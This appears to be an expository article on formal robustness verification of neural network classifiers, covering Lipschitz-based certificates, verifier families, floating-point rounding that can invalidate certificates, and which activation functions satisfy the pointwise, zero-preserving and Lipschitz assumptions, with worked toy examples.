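# Assumptions about activation functions and floating-point arithmetic in neural network verification

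## Certificates, Lipschitz constants and floating-point numbers

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, including untested ones. Most of the work is about classifiers, which assign an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most of it concerns whether a small change to the input can change the class, which is very often possible. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes changes that are too small to see on a display but still change a network's answer, and adds that such changes rarely turn up by chance. Passing many tests is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

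Proofs about neural networks are usually about an idealised network, an exact function on the real numbers built from matrices and nonlinear functions with a few convenient properties. Actual networks run on chips that round almost every result, and some use nonlinear functions without those properties, so a proof about the idealised network may not hold for the one that runs.

### Networks, margins and robustness

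A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector z from the layer before it (the first layer takes the input x), multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function φ:

a = Wz + b, then z = φ(a).

The new z is the input to the next layer. Training sets W and b, and the designer chooses φ. In the verification literature, φ is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. It is applied separately to each coordinate of the vector a. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

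A toy network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes is enough to try most of the ideas on:

a₁ = x₁ + x₂, a₂ = x₂ − 1, with scores y₁ = ReLU(a₁) and y₂ = ReLU(a₂).

Its first weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and its output layer passes the two hidden values through unchanged. At the input (1, 2) the scores are 3 and 1, so the network predicts class 1. The margin is the winning class's score minus a competing class's score, here 2. (With ten classes there would be nine margins.)

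A network is robust at x within distance ε if every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε gets the same class as x, where ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length. This holds whenever every margin is positive throughout that ball. Many verifiers instead limit the largest change to any single coordinate, which turns the ball into a box that linear inequalities can describe. For the toy network, the nearest input to (1, 2) at which the scores tie is (−1, 2), at distance 2, so the network is robust at (1, 2) for every ε below 2.

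A certificate is a verifier's statement that no input within ε of x changes the network's answer at x. It does not show that the answer is correct, since, as Brau and colleagues note, a network can be confidently wrong at x and still be certified there. Researchers therefore report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier also certifies. This can be much lower than plain accuracy. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), one network trained to be certifiable classifies 83.54% of small colour photographs correctly, but only 66.04% are both classified correctly and certified by a strong verifier, for changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel value.

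### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never issues a false certificate, which would declare an input robust even though the network classifies some other input within ε of it differently. It is complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, observe that a search for adversarial inputs is complete if it answers "robust" whenever it finds none, since it will always give that answer when none exist. That answer guarantees nothing, however, because the search can miss adversarial inputs that do exist.

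Verifiers that are both sound and complete often take too long to run. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a practical choice among soundness, completeness and finishing in a reasonable time, in which completeness is usually sacrificed. The resulting incomplete verifier is right when it certifies an input as robust, but it sometimes fails to certify a robust input, so a missing certificate is not evidence that an attack exists.

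In these definitions, whether "the network classifies that input differently" depends on how the network's scores are computed, for example in exact real numbers or in a particular floating-point format. Soundness is therefore always relative to a specific way of computing the scores.

### Three families of verifier

Solver-based verifiers turn the question into constraints and ask a general-purpose engine whether any input satisfies them all: x′ lies in the allowed region, each layer's equations hold, and a competing class scores at least as high as the original one. If no such input exists, the network is robust. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, did this with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique for deciding logical formulas whose basic statements are about arithmetic. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs 0), and once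 every ReLU has a fixed state the network is linear. With n ReLUs that makes up to 2ⁿ cases. The toy network has four; where both ReLUs are active its margin is x₁ + 1, which hits zero at x₁ = −1, and going through the other three by hand turns up no closer tie. Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, so bad worst cases are to be expected, but by splitting a ReLU into cases only when forced to they handled networks with 300 ReLUs from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Mixed-integer programming reaches the same end with a switch d that is 0 or 1. To encode y = max(0, t), it imposes

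y ≥ t, y ≥ 0, y ≤ t + M·d, y ≤ M·(1 − d),

where M is a constant larger than any size t can reach. Setting d = 0 forces y = t, and d = 1 forces y = 0. Both encodings describe a ReLU network exactly, which is why these methods can be complete.

Bound propagation pushes the whole region of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and computes an enclosure of all possible outputs. Intervals are the simplest enclosure. For the toy network at ε = 0.5, x₁ lies in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ in [1.5, 2.5], so y₁ lies in [2, 4] and y₂ in [0.5, 1.5]. Class 1 always scores higher, so the verifier can certify robustness. At ε = 0.75 the ranges become [1.5, 4.5] and [0.25, 1.75]. They overlap, and the proof fails even though the network is robust there, because both scores rise and fall with the same x₂ and separate intervals lose that link. Zonotopes keep it by writing every neuron as a linear expression in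 a shared set of unknowns, and polyhedral methods keep it by bounding each neuron above and below with linear functions of earlier ones. Either would find that y₁ − y₂ = x₁ + 1, which is at least 1.25 at this ε, and certify robustness. They also lose precision when a ReLU's input can have either sign, because they have to enclose its bent graph in a region with straight sides, and the loss accumulates with depth. Branch and bound recovers precision by splitting a failed problem into smaller ones and bounding each again. Bound propagation combined with branch and bound, run on graphics processors, is currently the best method. The tool α,β-CROWN used it to win the 2026 competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. On six networks trained for certifiability, however, the same tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems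 with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

The remaining family needs two definitions. A Lipschitz constant of a function f is a number L such that outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between inputs:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ increases by 5 over a step of length 1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and no other direction increases it more. So 5 is a Lipschitz constant of f, as is any larger number, such as 6, but 4 is not. A verifier may issue false certificates if the constant it uses is too small, while using a larger one than necessary makes it miss some valid certificates.

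For multiplication by a matrix W, the smallest valid L is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. *What Is a Matrix Norm?* (2021) lists the standard result that this norm equals the matrix's largest singular value. The toy network's first matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), leaves the vector (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), which is 1.414 times as long. It lengthens vectors in the direction (0.53, 0.85) the most, by a factor of 1.618, so ‖W‖₂ = 1.618. Adding a bias doesn't change L, because the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

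Lipschitz-based certification does not follow a region through the network at all. It bounds how fast each margin can change and checks that the margin at x is too big to run out within ε. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, multiply the spectral norms of all the layers but the last, then multiply by the length of the difference between the last matrix's rows for the two classes. That gives a Lipschitz constant L for the margin, provided the activation function never moves two numbers further apart, as ReLU never does. The verifier certifies x if, for every competing class,

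margin > L·ε.

In the toy network the rows differ by (1, −1), which has length 1.414, so L = 1.618 × 1.414 ≈ 2.29 and the check succeeds for ε up to about 0.87. On this example, intervals reach only 0.67, and the exact limit is 2. Multiplying the layers' worst cases gives a loose bound, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one the next layer stretches most. On an ordinary network the product is usually too large to certify much, but the method is useful on networks trained to keep L small and margins wide. It needs little computation, since the norms are computed once per network and each input then takes one run of the network and one comparison per competing class.

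### Floating-point numbers

Computers approximate real numbers with floating-point numbers, which are written in binary scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. In the notation of *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (2020), each has the form ±m × 2^(e−p). The significand m is a whole number of at most p bits, so p sets the precision. The exponent e sets the scale and lies in a fixed range. The IEEE 754 standard, published in 1985 and last revised in 2019, defines the formats relevant here.

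| Format | Significand bits (p) | Exponent bits | Unit roundoff (u) | Largest finite number | Smallest positive number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 5 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 65,504 | 2⁻²⁴ |
| float32 | 24 | 8 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ |
| float64 | 53 | 11 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ |

(Some authors list 23 and 52 significand bits for float32 and float64. The leading bit of an ordinary number is always 1, so the hardware does not store it.)

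The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers double at every power of two. Float32 numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, while those just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) are 2 apart. When an exact result falls between two floating-point numbers, the default rule is to round to the nearer one and to break a tie by choosing the one whose last significand bit is 0. The relative error of one such rounding is at most the unit roundoff u. The IEEE standard requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to behave as if the machine had computed the exact answer and then rounded it once. *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic?* (2020) notes that the standard recommends the same for exponentials and logarithms but does not require it. ReLU adds no rounding because it returns either its input or 0, but sigmoid and tanh use exponentials, which the standard does not require to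 be correctly rounded.

The bound u fails at both ends of the scale. A result too large for the format overflows to infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN, "not a number", which then contaminates everything computed from it. At the other end sit the subnormal numbers. They fill the gap between zero and the smallest number with a full-length significand, and they are evenly spaced, so their relative precision dwindles as they shrink. In float16, 2⁻¹³ × 2⁻¹³ should be 2⁻²⁶, but the smallest positive number is 2⁻²⁴ and the product rounds to 0. That is a relative error of 100%, though the absolute error is minute. (Some software replaces all subnormal results with zero anyway, for speed.)

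Rounding also breaks the associativity of addition, which proofs use without comment. Szász and colleagues give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between the neighbouring values 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2 and rounds to 2²⁴, so subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. Doing the subtraction first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, gives 1. Float64 can represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, so it gives 1 in either order. The result therefore depends on both the format and the order of operations. Each entry of Wz is a sum of as many products as the layer has inputs, often hundreds, and the hardware and its software libraries determine the order of addition. The survey *Floating-Point Arithmetic* reports that specialised machine-learning cores often lack clear documentation of their arithmetic, which makes it hard to prove anything about programs that run on them.

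### Two places where rounding enters

A verifier's own calculations can also introduce rounding errors, for example when it computes spectral norms, interval endpoints or solver steps. If rounding makes an upper bound slightly too low, the verifier may certify a property that is false even for the idealised network. To prevent this, Tobler and colleagues compute with exact fractions of unlimited length, and other tools round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

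The network's execution also rounds, and no amount of care inside the verifier touches that. Consider a network with one input x, one hidden neuron and two classes:

y₁ = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴, y₂ = 0.5.

In real arithmetic the two large constants cancel, and y₁ is x for any input near 1. At x = 1 the margin is 0.5 and its Lipschitz constant is 1, so a verifier with exact arithmetic certifies class 1 for ε = 0.25. In float32, the sum at x = 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so y₁ is 0 and the network predicts class 2. At x = 1.25 the sum rounds to 2²⁴ + 2, so y₁ is 2 and the network predicts class 1. The prediction changes within the certified distance, so the certificate, though correct for the real-number function, is false for the float32 program.

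Real-arithmetic soundness is soundness for the idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, while floating-point soundness is soundness for the network as it runs in a stated format. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, likewise distinguishes the certifier's computation from the network's, and found that Tobler and colleagues' certifier produced false certificates even though it computes with exact fractions.

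The judges of the verification competition also have to work around the gap between real-number and floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it in one fixed version of a standard software package. They concede that this finite-precision run may differ from the real-number function that most of the competing tools analyze. When an output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, they give the tool its points but do not count the result against a competing tool that claims to have proved that no counterexample exists.

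## How pointwise, zero-preserving and Lipschitz activations bound a network's sensitivity

Murray makes four assumptions about every activation function φ in a network:

1. φ is pointwise: one function of a single number acts on each coordinate of the vector separately.
2. φ is zero-preserving: φ(0) = 0.
3. φ is Lipschitz, with some constant L(φ).
4. Evaluating φ in floating point introduces no rounding.

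ReLU satisfies all four assumptions, as do the identity, the absolute value and hard tanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. The assumption about rounding matters only when the network runs in floating point. The other three also appear in proofs about exact real-number networks, often together in a single clause, but not every result needs all three. The check "margin > L·ε" relies on φ being pointwise and Lipschitz, and it is valid for any value of φ(0). Zero-preservation is used to bound how large the numbers inside the network can get.

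### From one number to a whole vector

For a function φ of one number, the Lipschitz condition is |φ(s) − φ(t)| ≤ L·|s − t|. If φ is smooth, the smallest valid L is the steepest slope of its graph. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the constants of common activation functions: 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for sigmoid, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth function close to ReLU.

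A layer, however, applies φ to a vector. Take two vectors a and a′. Because φ is pointwise, coordinate i of φ(a) depends on aᵢ and nothing else, so the inequality for single numbers holds in each coordinate, and the squares add up:

‖φ(a) − φ(a′)‖₂² = Σᵢ |φ(aᵢ) − φ(a′ᵢ)|² ≤ Σᵢ L²·|aᵢ − a′ᵢ|² = L²·‖a − a′‖₂².

Taking square roots gives

‖φ(a) − φ(a′)‖₂ ≤ L·‖a − a′‖₂.

The layer's Lipschitz constant does not depend on the number of neurons, so a layer of ten thousand ReLUs has the same constant as one ReLU. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove that the constant is L for every ℓp norm, defined as (Σᵢ |vᵢ|^p)^(1/p) with p ≥ 1. Setting p = 2 gives Euclidean length, and as p grows the norm approaches the size of the largest coordinate.

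A function that mixes coordinates can also have a Lipschitz constant, but it has to be derived for the whole vector and may depend on the norm. Bartlett and colleagues do this for max-pooling, which outputs the largest number in each of several windows of its input. If each coordinate falls in at most k windows, the constant in the p-norm is k^(1/p). With k = 9, that is 3 in Euclidean distance (p = 2) and 9 when p = 1. The pointwise assumption lets a verifier read the constant for a whole layer of activations off the graph of one function.

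### The product bound

Let z and z′ be the vectors that reach some layer when the network's inputs are x and x′. The layer multiplies by W, adds b and applies φ, so

‖φ(Wz + b) − φ(Wz′ + b)‖₂ ≤ L(φ)·‖W(z − z′)‖₂ ≤ L(φ)·‖W‖₂·‖z − z′‖₂.

The first step is the vector inequality for φ, and b cancels in it. The second is the definition of the spectral norm. One layer can therefore increase the distance between two vectors by a factor of at most L(φ)·‖W‖₂. Its outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the same argument applies again, and for a network f with K layers the factors multiply:

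‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L(φ₁)‖W₁‖₂ · L(φ₂)‖W₂‖₂ · … · L(φ_K)‖W_K‖₂ · ‖x − x′‖₂.

With ReLU, every L(φ) is 1, so only the spectral norms affect the bound. Ten layers of GELU contribute a factor of 1.13¹⁰ ≈ 3.4, and a verifier that assumed a constant of 1 for each layer could issue false certificates. Overestimating a constant keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier literature gives sigmoid a constant of 1, which is four times too large and loosens the bound by a factor of four for every sigmoid layer.

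φ(0) appears nowhere in this derivation. Each line compares two outputs of the same function, so adding a constant c to φ changes nothing: (φ(s) + c) − (φ(t) + c) = φ(s) − φ(t). A network of sigmoids, with φ(0) = 1/2, has a product bound that is exactly as valid as a ReLU network's.

The idea goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that named adversarial examples. It treated a deep network as a chain of operators, bounded each one and multiplied the bounds. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits it with the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant, to its authors' knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues computed the per-layer bounds for the image classifier AlexNet and found them large. They noted that a large upper bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, since the true constant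 may be much smaller, but a small one rules them out near any input with a decent margin. They therefore suggested penalising the bounds during training, which later work more or less did.

### From the product bound to a certificate

A certificate is about margins, which depend on the last layer in a particular way. That layer has no activation function (or, equivalently, has the identity), so the score of class i is wᵢ·z + bᵢ, where wᵢ is row i of the last weight matrix and z is the vector that reaches it. If i is the winning class and j a competitor, the margin is

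m(x) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + (bᵢ − bⱼ).

Changing the input to x′ changes z to z′. The biases cancel again, and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂·‖z − z′‖₂ ≤ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂·P·‖x − x′‖₂,

where P is the product bound for all the layers before the last. The number Lᵢⱼ = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂·P is the margin Lipschitz constant for classes i and j. For any x′ within ε of x it follows that

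m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Lᵢⱼ·ε,

which is positive whenever m(x) > Lᵢⱼ·ε. If this holds for every competing class, no input within ε changes the answer. Put the other way round, the certified radius is the smallest value of margin divided by constant over all the competing classes.

A simpler method replaces the row differences with a single constant L for the whole vector of scores. Brau and colleagues give the resulting radius as the margin divided by √2·L. The √2 appears because subtracting score j from score i is a dot product with a vector containing one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, which has length √2. Using the row difference never gives a smaller radius, and it gives a much larger one when two classes have similar rows. Suppose the last layer's rows are (10, 1) and (10, −1). The matrix has spectral norm 14.1, so the simpler method multiplies P by √2 × 14.1 = 20. The rows differ by (0, 2),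 which has length 2, so the row-difference method multiplies P by 2 and certifies a radius ten times as large.

The argument also works for distances other than Euclidean. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the radius for any ℓp norm as c·margin/L, with c = 2^(1/p)/2. When distance means the largest change to any coordinate, c is 1/2, because one score can fall by L·ε while the other rises by L·ε. The activation step stays the same for this distance, and only the matrix norm changes, becoming the largest row sum of absolute weights.

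Because P is the same for every input to a given network, the inputs with small margins are the ones to worry about. Bartlett and colleagues saw this with random noise on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Noise at scale 0.15 changed the predicted label on 5.86% of the images when they took the 100 with the lowest margins, and on 0.04% when they took images with high margins. (A deliberate attack would do better than noise, of course.)

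### A two-neuron example

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and no biases, whose first weight matrix is diag(1, 4). It leaves the first coordinate alone and multiplies the second by 4. The output layer passes both values through, so the scores are

y₁ = ReLU(x₁), y₂ = ReLU(4x₂).

At x = (3, 0.5) the scores are 3 and 2. The network predicts class 1 with a margin of 1.

The first matrix has spectral norm 4. The rows of the output matrix, (1, 0) and (0, 1), differ by (1, −1), which has length √2. The margin Lipschitz constant is therefore 4√2 ≈ 5.66, and the check 1 > 5.66·ε succeeds for every ε below 0.177.

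The true safe distance is easy to find in a network this small. Near x both ReLUs are active and the margin is x₁ − 4x₂. The margin falls fastest in the direction (−1, 4), at a rate of √(1² + 4²) = √17 ≈ 4.12 per unit of distance, so it reaches zero after 1/√17 ≈ 0.243, at the point (2.94, 0.735). The certified distance is 73% of the true distance. When the limit applies to the change in each coordinate instead, the certified distance is 0.125 and the true distance is 0.2.

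### Why the bound is loose, and looser with depth

The gap comes from multiplying two worst cases that cannot happen together. A perturbation is stretched by 4 only if it lies entirely along the second coordinate. To have the full √2 effect on the margin, it must reach the output layer split evenly between the coordinates, with opposite signs. A unit step along the second coordinate reaches the output layer as (0, 4) and changes the margin by 4. The largest change any unit step can cause is 4.12, which is below the product bound of 5.66.

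The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network can be computed exactly. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear, and *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) uses the fact that the exact Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the resulting matrices. The example has four cases, with margins x₁ − 4x₂, x₁, −4x₂ and 0. The steepest has slope √17, so the exact constant would certify the whole 0.243. But the number of cases grows very quickly with the number of ReLUs, as it does for solver-based verifiers, and the product bound is popular because it avoids searching through them.

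Even an exact Lipschitz constant can be too pessimistic if it is global, because it has to cover the steepest point anywhere in the input space. In the toy network with a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₂ − 1, the true distance from the input (1, 2) to the nearest tie is 2, but the product bound certifies a radius of only 0.87. Checking each case gives an exact global constant of √2, which with a margin of 2 certifies 1.41. The rest of the gap remains because the steepest case requires x₂ < 1, and the straight path to the nearest tie never enters that region. Murray's certificate works with any constant that is valid inside the ball around x, so a local constant would be enough, but a verifier would have to compute a new one for every input.

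Depth makes things worse quickly. Put a layer with weights diag(1, 4) before a layer with weights diag(4, 1), with ReLUs after each. Both matrices have spectral norm 4, so the product is 16. But each coordinate gets its factor of 4 from one layer and a factor of 1 from the other, and the pair's true constant is 4. Five such pairs, ten layers in all, have a true constant of 4⁵ = 1,024 and a product bound of 16⁵, about 1.05 million. The certified radius is about a thousand times too small. (The true constant isn't exactly modest here either. *Parseval Networks* (2017) makes the general point that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with its depth.)

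Skip connections also make the bound grow with depth. Many image classifiers compute x + g(x) in each block, adding the block's input to the output of a few layers g. Luo and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of such a block by 1 plus the constant of g, since the changes in x and g(x) may point in the same direction. If every g has a constant of 0.5, the bound for twenty successive blocks is 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300.

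### Training for small constants and wide margins

The mismatch between layers disappears if no layer has a favourite direction. An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. A product of square orthogonal matrices is again orthogonal, and multiplying their norms, 1 × 1 × 1 and so on, gives exactly the norm of the product. Brau and colleagues trace this approach to Parseval networks, whose training adds a penalty

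(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²_F

for each weight matrix, where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal. In practice training only gets W close to orthogonal, so a verifier still has to bound the norm it ends up with. Later methods build the constraint in, by computing W from unconstrained parameters through a formula whose result always has norm at most 1. Dividing a matrix by its own spectral norm is the simplest version. It caps the largest stretch but leaves the others uneven, so some of the mismatch survives. And no constraint on the weights removes the loss due to ReLU, which blocks the signal from inactive neurons while the bound assumes that every neuron might pass it on.

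A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself increase the certified radius. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by ten reduces the constant tenfold, but it also reduces every margin tenfold, so the radius stays the same. Training therefore has to increase the ratio of margin to constant. One common loss function is max(0, √2·L·ε − margin), with the margin counted in favour of the correct class. This loss is zero once an example is both correctly classified and certifiable at ε. Leino and colleagues' method, GloRo, which produced the kind of network that Tobler and colleagues' certifier handles, gets a similar effect by adding an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. This class has the highest score exactly when the certificate fails, so ordinary training against misclassification also trains against failed certificates.

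A margin is a poor guide to robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on a single CIFAR-10 image, chosen as an illustration. An ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34 by the formula margin/√2. The second network is therefore safe over more than three times the distance with one-thirtieth of the margin.

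The pointwise assumption is one limit on what such training can do. Zhang and colleagues study perturbations that change each coordinate by at most ε. They measure distance as the largest change in any coordinate, and consider networks with pointwise activations whose layers each have Lipschitz constant 1 under that measure. Their test case is logical AND, which takes d inputs, each 0 or 1, and assigns class 1 only if all of them are 1. Any two different inputs are at distance 1, so there is a function with Lipschitz constant 1 that classifies every input correctly with a certified radius of 1/2. They prove that no such network can certify a radius of more than 1/(2d) on every input. For d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, that is about 0.0006.

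The reason for this limit can be seen in a single neuron, whose absolute weights sum to at most 1. At least one of its d weights must then have an absolute value of at most 1/d, so flipping that input barely changes the neuron's output, although it should change the answer. Activations that sort their coordinates avoid this limit, but sorting isn't pointwise. The result concerns worst-case data and only this distance measure, so it isn't evidence against Euclidean certificates, but it helps explain why Lipschitz certification has worked better for Euclidean distance.

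### What zero-preservation is for

Everything so far has been about differences between two vectors. Some proofs also need the size of a single vector, and one way to get it is to make the second vector zero:

‖φ(a)‖₂ = ‖φ(a) − φ(0)‖₂ ≤ L(φ)·‖a − 0‖₂ = L(φ)·‖a‖₂.

The first equality is true only because φ(0) = 0. Murray uses this inequality to bound the activations for all inputs in the ball at once. No input within ε of x is longer than r₀ = ‖x‖₂ + ε. From there the bound moves forward one layer at a time:

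r_ℓ = L(φ_ℓ)·(‖W_ℓ‖₂·r_{ℓ−1} + ‖b_ℓ‖₂).

The matrix stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm, the bias adds at most its own length, and the activation multiplies the length by at most its Lipschitz constant. So for every input in the ball, r_ℓ is at least the length of layer ℓ's output, and therefore at least the absolute value of each coordinate. In the two-neuron example with ε = 0.1, r₀ is 3.14 and r₁ is 12.6. The hidden vector is never longer than 3.9 in that ball, so this bound is loose, for the same reason as the product bound.

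Biases cancel out of the Lipschitz constant but count in full toward the magnitude bound. Murray needs the magnitude bound because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers being rounded, and overflow depends on how large those numbers can get. For example, the float32 version of the network y₁ = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ changes its answer inside a certified ball. The two large constants do not affect the network's Lipschitz constant, but its magnitude bound for inputs within 0.25 of 1 is r₁ = 2²⁴ + 1.25, and at that size float32 is far too coarse for a margin of 0.5.

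If φ(0) isn't zero, the repair takes one extra term. By the triangle inequality,

‖φ(a)‖₂ ≤ ‖φ(a) − φ(0)‖₂ + ‖φ(0)‖₂ ≤ L(φ)·‖a‖₂ + ‖φ(0)‖₂.

In a layer of m neurons, the vector φ(0) has the same number in all m coordinates, so its length is √m·|φ(0)|. The recurrence for the radii becomes

r_ℓ = L(φ_ℓ)·(‖W_ℓ‖₂·r_{ℓ−1} + ‖b_ℓ‖₂) + √m·|φ_ℓ(0)|.

Unlike the Lipschitz constant, the added term depends on the layer's width. For 1,024 sigmoids it is 32 × 0.5 = 16. Without this term the bound would be false, because at a = 0 the output has length 16 while L(φ)·‖a‖₂ is 0. Later layers multiply the 16 by their own norms, so it can become a sizeable part of the final bound. Every sigmoid output is also below 1, so the output vector is shorter than √1,024 = 32 however large a gets. A verifier can use the smaller of the two bounds.

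The network can also be rewritten so that its activations preserve zero, by subtracting φ(0) from φ and adding W·φ(0) to the next layer's bias, where W is the next layer's weight matrix and φ(0) again stands for the vector. In real arithmetic, the rewritten network computes the same function, and the magnitude removed from the activations is now in the bias. In floating-point arithmetic, the two versions perform different operations and may round differently, so a guarantee about one version's floating-point behaviour doesn't automatically transfer to the other.

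### The same assumptions in generalisation bounds

Certification isn't the only place where these assumptions travel together. A generalisation bound limits how often a trained classifier will be wrong on new examples, given how it does on the training examples. Bartlett and colleagues prove one for networks without biases whose activations are Lipschitz and zero-preserving. With high probability, the error rate on new examples is at most the share of training examples with margin below γ, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. The main one is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

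‖X‖₂·R/(γ·n),

where n is the number of training examples, ‖X‖₂ measures the combined size of their inputs, and R is the product bound times a correction for how far the weight matrices lie from chosen reference matrices. The threshold γ can be any positive number. The constant-to-margin ratio that decides a certificate is here too, applied to a whole training set.

Their proof assigns the assumptions the same roles. It approximates the set of all possible networks by a finite collection, layer by layer. It uses only the Lipschitz property to track how an approximation error in one layer spreads through later ones. To count the approximations each layer requires, it needs a bound on the size of that layer's input, and this is where it subtracts σ(0), their notation for φ(0), inside the norm, exactly as in the magnitude bound. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024), which studies heat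 maps of the pixels that influence a network's output, assumes a 1-Lipschitz φ with φ(0) = 0 for the same purpose, bounding the length of the network's output by a product of per-layer constants times a bound on the input.

Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms rose and fell with the gap between test error and training error, and was larger for random labels. But it kept growing during training after that gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth, because the margins were growing too.

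## Activation functions that break an assumption, and what verifiers do about them

For a network computing with exact real numbers, the three assumptions that matter are that the activation function is pointwise, zero-preserving and Lipschitz. Seven of the twelve functions in this table satisfy all three, and the other five break at least one. The Lipschitz constants are for Euclidean distance.

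| Function | Definition | Pointwise? | Value at 0 | Smallest Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | max(αt, t), 0 < α < 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute value | \|t\| | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Hard tanh | t clipped to [−1, 1] | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Tanh | (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/(eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ) | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | yes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eᵗ) | yes | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 1 |
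| GELU | t·Φ(t), Φ the normal distribution function | yes | 0 | 1.129 |
| SiLU (Swish) | t·sigmoid(t) | yes | 0 | 1.100 |
| Step | 0 if t < 0, otherwise 1 | yes | 1 | none |
| MaxMin, GroupSort | sorts small groups of coordinates | no | 0 | 1 |
| Softmax | e^(tᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(tⱼ) | no | 1/n in each of n coordinates | 1/2 |

For a smooth pointwise function, the constant is the steepest slope, which Luo and colleagues calculate separately for each function. A sigmoid with output s has slope s(1 − s), which peaks at 1/4 when s = 1/2. The slope of softplus is itself a sigmoid, so it approaches 1 without reaching it. The slopes of GELU and SiLU go slightly above 1. Both functions have slope 1/2 at zero, so they drop below the line y = t, and they must then rise faster than the line to approach it again. GELU is steepest at t = √2 and SiLU at about t = 2.40. Their exact constants are 1.12890… and 1.09983…,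 which the table lists rounded up because a constant that is even slightly too small is not a valid bound.

### Functions that are not zero at zero

For sigmoid and softplus, only the magnitude bound needs repair. A verifier can either add the term √m·|φ(0)| to the bound or subtract φ(0) from the activation and adjust the next layer's bias to compensate. For sigmoid, the shifted activation is ½·tanh(t/2), and each bias in the next layer increases by half the sum of its row of weights.

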